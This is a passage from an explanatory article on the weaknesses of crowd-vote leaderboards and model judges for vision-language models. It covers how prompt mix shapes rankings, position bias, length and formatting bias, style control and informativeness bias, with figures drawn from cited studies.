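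The comparisons include more requests for captions, jokes and stories than the ordinary chats, and fewer questions about homework, code and diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect people use the ordinary chats to get free help with everyday work. If so, the prompts that determine the ranking are a poor sample of the tasks for which people need a correct answer.

On Arena's vision board of 13 March 2026, scores ran from 883 to 1288. The tenth-placed model scored 1245, so the rating formula predicts that the leader would beat it only 56% of the time.

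The mix of prompts changes over time. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, and since 12 May it has counted those votes. The prompts in these comparisons are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. In 2025, a popular image generator attracted many image-generation requests, which the site had to remove from its vision data. A model's score can therefore change because people ask different things, even if the model and its rivals stay the same.

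### The same score from different abilities

Suppose model A beats model B on 80% of captioning prompts but only 20% of chart questions that take several steps. Its overall result depends on how many prompts of each kind people happen to send:

| Captions | Chart questions | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 38% | −85 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 62% | +85 |

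Neither model changes between rows. At an even mix they look equally good, although each is far better than the other at something.

Two models on WildVision came close to this. Both had more than 1,800 comparisons, and their overall scores were two points apart:

| Model | Overall | Analytical | Descriptive | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 1061 | 1099 | 1041 | 1090 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-34B | 1059 | 1068 | 1104 | 1021 |

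Based on these scores, Gemini should win about 60% of their contests on recognition and lose about 59% on description. The overall column would not help someone choose between the two models for identifying objects.

An overall ranking is especially likely to hide changes in joint ability if few prompts require it. Suppose that 5% of votes are on prompts that combine several skills, and that a model wins 20% of these and half of all its comparisons. The model then improves until it wins 80% of the combined prompts, while its results on other prompts stay the same. On the combined prompts alone, it moves from 241 Elo points behind its opponents to 241 points ahead. But its overall win rate rises by only 3 percentage points (5% of the 60-point gain), from 50% to 53%, which is about 21 Elo points.

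That is still enough to change a close ranking. On the March board, 21 extra points would have lifted the fifth-placed model to second. But the developer could have gained the same 21 points by winning about 3 percentage points more of the other 95% of comparisons, for example with better captions, and the score wouldn't show the difference.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Suppose two models both recommend the one-litre carton of milk, but only one gives the right prices per litre. A shopper who checks the sums will vote for that answer. Another shopper may vote for the other answer because it is friendlier or more detailed, and both votes go into the ranking formula in the same way.

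Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the data used to calculate the scores. On WildVision, voters can add a reason for their choice, but the Bradley-Terry fit uses only the result. Chou and colleagues say that their benchmark measures preference and doesn't explicitly test factual accuracy.

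A vote also only compares two answers. One VisionArena user uploaded a transport map and asked which line connects Trolskaholm to Solköping. To answer, a model has to read the station names, find both stations and follow one line through many crossings. The correct answer is the Ferry Line, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the Sunrise line, GPT-4o the Midnight line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Bullet line. If a voter had compared any two of these wrong answers and picked the more convincing one, the winning model would have received the same credit as for a correct answer.

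Votes and test scores can therefore disagree considerably. In Lu and colleagues' results, CogVLM scored 32.1% on the college-level test MMMU and Claude 3 Haiku scored 50.2%, but CogVLM was slightly ahead in the votes, with 1016 points to 1002. Most voters weren't asking college-level questions, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but a high place in the votes is weak evidence of accuracy on a hard test.

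A high place on an image leaderboard doesn't show that a model is especially good with images. LMSYS (2024) found that its first image ranking was close to its ranking for text-only chats. This could be because strong language models are also good at using images, or because voters reward the same kind of writing in both, and the overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the choice of rivals matters

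The Borda count is an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets points for every rival placed below it. For pairwise votes, the equivalent is a model's average chance of winning against the whole field. Siththaranjan and colleagues define it as

BC(a) = (1 / N) × Σ p(a, b),

where N is the number of alternatives and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. They prove that if every pair meets equally often and there are enough votes, Bradley-Terry scores put the alternatives in exactly the same order as their Borda counts.

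The reason is fairly simple. In the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When all pairs meet equally often, a model with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the average win rates. (The proof also covers a version that slightly shrinks extreme scores.)

The theorem is about learning from people's preferences in order to train a model, but leaderboards use the same formula. It means that a model's place depends on who else is in the ranking. Take three models that meet equally often:

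| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 57.5% |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 40% | 20% | – | 30% |

A beats B more often than B beats A, but B ranks first by roughly 25 Elo points because it does so well against C. If the site removes C, A moves ahead of B, even though the votes between A and B are the same.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for this effect in more than 100,000 real votes on text-only models. They recalculated the ranking without one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models. Some models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random produced only part of this movement. The evidence is from text chats, but the formula is the same for images.

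The calculation also ignores how much each choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. A minority badly needs to know about it, but the majority's mild preference wins. On an image leaderboard, a voter who finds one caption a little livelier counts as much as one who would have lost money because of a misread chart.

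Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to the kinds of comparison that appear more often, so that heavily used models don't dominate. This brings the calculation closer to one in which all pairs meet equally often, but it doesn't correct for the mix of prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. In the example with captions and charts, A and B would then tie regardless of the mix of prompts people sent. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and a group for combined skills would count only if they included it.

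### What category boards recover

The most common remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt. According to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, each category ranking uses the same method as the main one but includes only conversations with that category's tag. A conversation can have several tags or none.

These boards do show differences. In VisionArena, GPT-4o ranked second overall but first on text reading, coding and diagrams. Reka Flash ranked 11th overall but 15th on diagrams. A buyer who needs a model for diagrams should look at the diagram ranking first.

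The rankings give much less information about combined skills. VisionArena's eight content categories are captioning, text reading, entity recognition, coding, homework, diagrams, humour and creative writing. None is for spatial reasoning, planning or the use of several skills together. The diagram category comes closest, because Chou and colleagues found that 80.6% of its prompts also had the text-reading tag. But 46.3% of the captioning prompts had that tag too, so it often marks requests that involve little more than a description.

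A site could rank models on only the prompts tagged for both diagrams and text reading. That would be an improvement, but each model would have fewer votes, so its score would be less certain. The ranking would also still be based on preferences, so a model might win on a flowchart by copying the labels correctly and explaining them well, without following the arrows.

Prompt-specific rankings use software that learns from past votes to predict each model's strength on a particular prompt, instead of giving each model one fixed score. For the milk question, the software could draw on votes about other questions with prices and labels. This could recover differences that broad categories average away, without anyone having to define a category for each combination of skills. But where prompts that combine skills are rare, the software has to rely on votes about simpler ones, and it still predicts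 only which answer people would prefer.

### What a "both bad" vote adds

A vote for "both bad" is the only one that says an answer wasn't good enough, rather than better or worse than another. In VisionArena, 5,796 of the 30,000 comparisons (19%) ended this way. The share varied a lot by category:

| Category | "Both bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Captioning | 11.3% |
| Creative writing | 14.2% |
| Humour | 18.5% |
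| Text reading | 20.6% |
| Coding | 29.4% |
| Homework | 31.1% |

A ranking doesn't show how often voters judged both answers bad. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so a "both bad" vote can't lower both models' scores. A leaderboard for homework questions could therefore look the same whether every model usually fails or usually succeeds. Publishing each model's "both bad" rate next to its score would help, although that rate would also depend on which models it was compared with, since a good answer from either model makes a "both bad" vote less likely.

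Arena's newer source of votes doesn't show when both models fail. In the comparisons it creates from ordinary chats, users can pick a winner or skip, and the site discards the skips. These chats bring in harder prompts, for which a record of both models failing would be especially useful.

Chou and colleagues also used the "both bad" votes to find weaknesses in spatial reasoning and planning. They searched the prompts with such votes and collected ten images on which most or all of the models failed. They published detailed results for nine tasks, and no model they tested solved five of them: the transport map, a chess position, a meme, a word drawn on a grid, and a pair of coloured grids to copy out as text. Several of these clearly require more than one skill. In the chess task, a model has to identify the pieces, work out where they stand and plan a move.

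The researchers used the votes only to decide where to look, and still had to read the answers and work out the correct ones themselves. Ten hand-picked images can show that leading models of 2024 failed at such tasks, but they can't show how often or be used to rank the models. Llama 3.2 11B solved two of the nine tasks and the August 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none, although Gemini did far better in the researchers' automatic comparisons. The researchers had looked for prompts that the leading models failed, which biased the selection against Gemini.

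The results also don't show which step went wrong. In the map example, a model may have misread a station name, confused two colours or lost track of the line where it crossed another. Control questions like those for the fuel price could narrow this down, but they would turn the user's prompt into part of a fixed test.

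## The order of the answers changes the verdict

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the comparison. Suppose a judge model reads two replies to the milk question and picks the first. A tester then swaps their order without changing the text. If the judge again picks the first reply, it has chosen the one it rejected before.

Testers mostly use three measures of this:

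- Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.
- The first-place share is how often the judge picks whichever answer comes first, counting both orders. Without position bias it is 50%.
- Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the right answer in both orders.

A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero on both consistency and pair accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy is still 50% if the right answer is listed first in half the cases.

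### The pull of first place

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one more term to allow for order:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(d + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here d is how much better the judge finds the first answer than the second, and b is the judge's bias towards the first position. A negative b means the judge favours the second position.

Take a pair in which one answer is better by 0.5, and a judge with b = 1. The better answer wins 82% of the time when it comes first (σ(1.5)) and 38% when it comes second (1 − σ(0.5)). If the two verdicts are independent, the possible results are as follows, next to those for a judge with no position bias:

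| Result over both orders | b = 1 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins twice | 31% | 39% |
| Worse answer wins twice | 11% | 14% |
| First place wins twice | 51% | 23.5% |
| Second place wins twice | 7% | 23.5% |

The biased judge reverses its verdict on about 58% of pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. Its average win rate for the better answer is 60%, compared with 62% for the unbiased judge, so the bias has little effect on the average despite the frequent reversals.

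The unbiased judge also flips on 47% of pairs because the answers are close and its choice is uncertain, so low consistency alone is poor evidence of position bias. The imbalance between the last two rows is much better evidence. The ratio of those two rows is e^(2b) for any d, so a tester can estimate b as half the natural logarithm of the ratio.

The formula also predicts that order matters less when one answer is clearly better. With d = 3 and the same pull, the better answer wins 98% of the time when shown first and 88% when shown second. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports this pattern for judges comparing how easy two texts are for students to read, and most of the position bias occurred on close pairs.

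### The first swap experiments

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers to each of 80 text questions and asked three judges to compare them in both orders. In another prompt, they renamed the two assistants to check whether a judge favoured an answer for its position or for the assistant's name.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistent (%) | Favours first (%) | Favours second (%) | Format error (%) |
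|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2 | 11.2 | 28.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2 | 38.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2 | 28.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Changing the names barely affected GPT-4's results. GPT-4's 30% to 5% split gives a b of about 0.9, close to the value in the example. This estimate is rough because the judges could also call a tie.

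The test was deliberately hard, since one model wrote both answers and even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues left these samples out of their main experiments, partly because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al., 2024) found the same problem with questions about images. Two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, consistently favoured the answer in one position when comparing pairs. When the prompt for ranking a batch of answers contained the sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that sequence in 88.2% of its responses. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so LLaVA was almost certainly copying the prompt. Adding more examples to the prompt reduced the copying.

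Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4V the same comparisons six times, and its verdicts were fairly consistent (0.836 on average). But a judge that always picks the first answer would score perfectly on this test, because repeating a comparison doesn't change the order of the answers.

Small open models still had severe position bias a year later. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of paired answers and captions about charts and checked whether the judge's decision changed. The models' bias scores ranged from 35.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 79.2% for XGen-MM.

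In their results, LLaVA-Next agreed with the reference verdicts about 75% of the time, yet its position bias was 77.0%. A verdict that changes with the order can match the reference in only one of the two orders, so if 77% of verdicts change, average agreement over both orders can't exceed 61.5%. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the 75% must be inflated by an order in which the model's position bias happened to favor the reference verdicts.

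### Newer judges and other languages

MM-JudgeBench, a set of more than 60,000 comparisons in 25 languages, brings the evidence on image judges up to 2026. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built it by translating the questions and answers of two English sets while keeping the images. One set covers general image questions and the other covers charts. They tested 22 models and measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders, in percentage points:

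| Judge | General image questions | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.49 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.58 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.36 | 0.91 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40.56 | 3.50 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 55.90 | 5.87 |

Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 61.9% accuracy on the general questions, with roughly 80% in one order and 44% in the other. Among the stronger closed models, GPT-5-Mini had the lowest bias. Grok-4.1-Fast's bias was very high, even though its average accuracy was 71.3%.

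A large difference in accuracy between the two orders is good evidence of position bias, but a small one, like those for charts, may only mean that the right answers were evenly spread. If the right answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time in either order, and the difference is zero. LLaVA-Critic-7B scored only 1.98 on these charts but 39.6 in *Judging the Judges*, which measured how often the decision changed. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap.

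Bias was higher outside English in all three model families tested. It rose from 11.0 to 14.4 points for Qwen3-VL, from 15.8 to 31.2 for InternVL-3.5, and from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma-3. One plausible reason is that the judges understood the translated answers less well, so their verdicts depended less on quality and more on order.

The broadest evidence on the strongest models of spring 2026 comes from text. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons and measured how often each chose the answer shown first. That share was within half a point of 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 3.8 points away for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, so running it again would have given the same biased verdicts.

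A judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% in that test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Haiku's verdict depended on their order. In 794 of these, Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

A judge that picks the answer shown first about 50% of the time doesn't necessarily give stable verdicts either, since it may favour the first position on some questions and the second on others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of text judges published in November, found that the verdict stayed the same in 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. The judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. The other changes presumably involved ties.

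### Order also matters when there is only one answer

A tester might try to avoid the problem by having the judge grade each answer separately. The judge then usually works from a rubric, which lists the possible scores and what each one means. But choosing a score from a list amounts to answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the scores in the rubric affects which one the judge chooses.

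Researchers gave six open models a five-point rubric in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time, regardless of the quality of the answers. When grading summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B picked the last 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout.

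These leanings are modest, but they can change which answer wins. Reordering the rubric changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the questions. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Someone grading answers to the milk question on reading, arithmetic and clarity could therefore get different scores by listing arithmetic first.

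Averaging over several random orders worked about as well as the balanced design, and most of the improvement came from the first three to five orders. Averaging brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. The experiments used only text, so they don't show how large the effect is when a judge also examines an image.

### Human voters

People seem to have much less position bias than many judge models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human comparisons of text answers, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%. This preference may not be bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If it is all bias, b is about −0.1, which would leave the 62% win rate in the earlier example almost unchanged when the order is random.

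On a voting site, which is not where these annotators worked, visitors see two answers side by side. Each pair normally gets one vote in one arrangement, so nobody can tell whether swapping the answers would change that vote. A site that assigns sides at random could still estimate the average effect of position by counting how often the answer on the left wins.

### What each repair removes

The simplest fix is to show each pair once, in random order. A fixed order can make the results badly misleading. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* describes an evaluator whose accuracy was initially reported in 2026 as 94.9%, measured with the preferred reply always shown first. When pairs were shown in both orders, the evaluator picked whichever reply came first both times in 75.8% of them.

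Zheng and colleagues preferred a stricter method. They ran every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls, counted a win only if both verdicts agreed, and called the rest ties. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), among others, still uses this rule. A third option is to keep both verdicts and estimate b along with the models' strengths. According to *DIAL* (2026), statisticians added order effects to the Bradley-Terry model as early as 1977.

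For the pair with d = 0.5 and b = 1, the better answer's win rate depends on the method:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Judge without position bias | 62% |
| Better answer always first | 82% |
| Random order | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreements count as ties (half a win each) | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 73% |
| Both orders, b estimated and removed | 62% |

Randomizing the order stops either model from gaining an unfair advantage over many comparisons, but each verdict is still biased, and the average win rate moves towards 50%. With b = 3, the better answer would win only 52% of the time, and its lead would shrink from 87 Elo points to 16. Running each comparison in both orders and counting disagreements as ties gives the same average, but it also shows the tester which verdicts depended on the order.

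Dropping the pairs whose verdict changes with the order removes b but exaggerates the difference in quality, because it keeps only the pairs on which two uncertain verdicts happened to agree. The choice can matter a lot. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the verdict depended on the order in between 8% and 84% of a judge's comparisons, with a median of 40%.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) argues for modelling the bias, because collecting more comparisons can't remove it. In the example, more comparisons in random order would only measure the 60% more precisely. A tester can estimate b because the answers stay the same while their order changes. The method's weakness is that it assumes one fixed b per judge. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 contradict this assumption, so a tester would have to estimate b again for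 each task and prompt.

Even a complete correction for order leaves other biases in place. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to find the five best of 30 answers. Taking a majority vote over both orders left the share they found at 61%, because the judges still favoured more elaborate answers.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model judging answers to image questions picks the right one in both orders. GPT-4.1 judged 1,247 comparisons with known right answers, first with a plain prompt and then with several methods for improving it. TextGrad revises the prompt using labelled examples. Selective LWE, the paper's own method, rejudges pairs whose verdict changes with the order, using instructions that the model refines as it goes.

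| Method | Accuracy in one order (%) | Consistency (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62.9 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 27.2 |
| TextGrad | 73.0 | 74.9 | 61.5 | 13.4 |
| Selective LWE | 67.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |

(The last column is consistency minus pair accuracy.)

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 19.9% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and chose the wrong answer in both orders on 27.2%. Swapping reveals only the changed verdicts, so it would miss nearly three quarters of the errors in an average run. Selective LWE made the judge far more consistent but did not reduce the number of pairs it got wrong in both orders. TextGrad halved that number but made the judge slightly less consistent.

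A judge may also give a consistent verdict on two wrong answers, like those the models gave about the transport map. If the judge prefers the same wrong answer in both orders, the comparison passes every position check and counts as a win.

The repairs also don't help if a judge can't tell whether an answer combined the evidence correctly. Suppose two replies to the milk question are equally well written, but only one has the right prices per litre, and the judge doesn't notice the difference. For that judge d is zero, so the correct reply wins 50% of the time once the order is balanced. A developer could teach a model to match every label to its carton and do the arithmetic, and its win rate on such questions would stay at 50%.

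## Longer and more detailed answers win too often

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right may still prefer one because of how it is written. Take the reply "The one-litre carton is cheaper." A model could expand it in three ways:

- by repeating the point in more words, which changes only the length;
- by adding a heading, bold text and a list, which changes the formatting;
- by adding the price per litre, the brand or how long the milk keeps, which changes the amount of detail.

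Unlike extra length or formatting, added detail gives the shopper new information, which may be useful, irrelevant or wrong. Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer even when it is no better. Informativeness bias is a tendency to prefer the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts that answer. Real answers tend to combine length, good formatting and detail, so researchers have to separate these properties deliberately.

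### Padding and formatting the same content

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges prefer longer answers. They took 23 text answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

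A year later, in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on answers about images. They had GPT-4 lengthen the answers without seeing the images, while keeping each answer's intent. GPT-4V then scored the answers 0.6 points higher on average on a five-point scale, and Gemini scored them 0.75 points higher. This is weaker evidence about length alone, because GPT-4 could add details while keeping an answer's intent.

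Newer text judges differ a lot. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, the content was identical but only one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

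| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Correcting only for length would miss nearly all of Claude's bias. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

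Soumik also cut some answers short, so that the longer answer was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The judges can evidently detect missing content in text, though several also reward padding.

Developers can introduce a formatting bias by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a significant bias, and that exploiting such biases can raise a model's leaderboard rank.

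### A bare right answer against a reasoned wrong one

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs of answers to image questions. In one task, the right answer is a bare statement such as "Final Answer: 6", and the wrong one is longer step-by-step reasoning from a strong model. In two other tasks, both answers contain reasoning, but one is much longer. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

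| Judge | Right answer bare, wrong one reasoned (%) | Right answer short, wrong one long (%) | Right answer long, wrong one short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.54 | 76.92 | 40.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.38 | 60.62 | 52.62 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 20.63 | 47.38 | 72.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.33 | 61.23 | 74.46 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 35.52 | 52.47 | 45.54 |

Random guessing would score 50% in every column. Most of the judges, including these five, had instructions to put the correctness of the final answer first and not to prefer longer reasoning by default, so instructing the judges is not enough to solve the problem.

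Length alone can't explain Qwen's 3.54%. When both answers contained reasoning, Qwen tended to pick the shorter one. It chose the longer answer 23% of the time when that answer was wrong and 40% of the time when it was right. Qwen seems to favor answers with some reasoning, but not a lot. GPT-5 tended to pick the longer answer.

The task with bare answers is also unusually hard because it uses only questions on which none of the models that supplied the answers had reasoned correctly. A judge that can't solve such a question may make the same mistake that appears in the worked answer, and prefer that answer as a result. LLaVA scored highest of all the models tested, at 35.52%, but it was close to guessing on most of the other tasks, so this score probably reflects guessing more than skill.

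Ordinary training data made a length bias worse. After training on about 142,000 pairs from public collections, Qwen picked the right answer 97.85% of the time when it was the shorter one, but only 6.46% of the time when it was the longer one. It had learned to choose the shorter reasoning almost every time, so a test that included only pairs where the shorter answer was right would have made it look like an excellent judge.

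The researchers then trained this model further, adding about 13,000 pairs in which short and long answers were each sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its score on the bare answers rose to 32.40%, a large improvement, but the judge still chose the wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

### What voters reward

People who vote on image chats also favor longer answers. The standard way to measure and correct for this is style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied to its leaderboard. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

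P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between their answers on one style feature, such as length, scaled to make the features comparable. Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The software fits all the strengths and effects to the votes at once, then ranks the models by strength alone. This estimates how the models would rank if their answers always had the same length and formatting.

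Chou and colleagues fitted this formula to the VisionArena votes. They also counted the named entities in each answer, such as people and places, as a rough measure of how specific it was. These are some of the effects they found:

| Prompts | Length | Bold text | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
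| Humour | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Entity recognition | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the scaled length measure wins 61% of captioning votes (σ(0.46)) and 55% of homework votes. Lists and headings have almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

Chou and colleagues suggest that most models can describe the main contents of a picture, so voters who see two acceptable captions decide by style. This fits the low share of "both bad" votes on captions. Homework answers are more likely to be plainly wrong, so voters can also judge them by correctness.

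With style control, InternVL2 26B and Reka Flash fell in the ranking in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose. On the researchers' own set of 500 prompts, InternVL2 26B's answers averaged 515 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 155 for Claude 3 Haiku. The length of InternVL2's answers therefore accounted for much of its high place on the original leaderboard.

The correction can also remove credit for real quality. If longer captions win because they mention more of what is in the picture, the regression would attribute that advantage to length and subtract it. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with a later extension that adjusts for how positive an answer sounds, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

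A site that applied the overall coefficient of 0.27 to every prompt would correct too little for length on captions and too much on homework. The estimate also depends on the length gap between models varying from prompt to prompt. If one model's answers were always longer than its rivals' by the same amount, no one could tell from the votes whether it won because it was stronger or because its answers were longer.

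Testers use the same idea with judge models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression to a text judge's preferences and uses it to predict what they would be if the answers were the same length. This adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But if voters there also favor longer answers, matching their ranking more closely is weak evidence that the judge got better at recognizing correct answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a voting leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

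None of these features measures whether an answer matches the image, because an invented detail can add as many words as a true one.

### When the extra detail is wrong

In one example, a user asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the photo. One answer points this out, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. A judge model picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, had correctly answered that the name wasn't visible.

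*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce informativeness bias. The researchers measured the bias on pairs of answers from two existing benchmarks for judges, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, for which people had already chosen the better answer. They gave GPT-4o each pair without the image and told it to ignore correctness and pick the more informative answer, meaning the more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed one.

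They then split the pairs into two subsets. In the *informativeness-driven* subset, people preferred the more informative answer. In the *correctness-driven* subset, people preferred the less informative one, presumably because the other contained a mistake. If accuracy is the share of pairs on which a judge agrees with people, the three measures are:

informativeness bias = accuracy on the informativeness-driven subset − accuracy on the correctness-driven subset

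length bias = accuracy where people preferred the longer answer − accuracy where they preferred the shorter one

image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.45% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs with the image and 65.46% without it, so its image reliance was only 0.99 points. The biases were much larger:

| Judge | All pairs (%) | Informativeness-driven (%) | Correctness-driven (%) | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
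|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

An accuracy of about 66% is low for this mix of pairs. Only 32% of them are correctness-driven, so a program that always picked the more informative answer, without seeing the image, would agree with people 68% of the time and beat every judge in the table.

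Zou and colleagues removed this advantage by sampling the pairs so that misleading detail was as common as helpful detail. Accuracy then fell to about 55%. GPT-4o's figures in the table, 85.3% and 26.3%, likewise average 55.8%.

The researchers also tested whether informativeness bias is just length bias. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, and the researchers kept the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length explains some of the bias but probably not most of it.

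Matching lengths this way may have made the 44.6 somewhat too high. People chose between the original answers, but the judge saw one of them in a repetitive version. On correctness-driven pairs, that was often the answer people had preferred, so a judge that marked it down for repetition would look biased towards detail.

### How a wrong answer about the milk wins

Here are two possible replies to the question about the milk cartons:

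- "The one-litre carton. It costs $3.20 a litre and the other costs $3.50."
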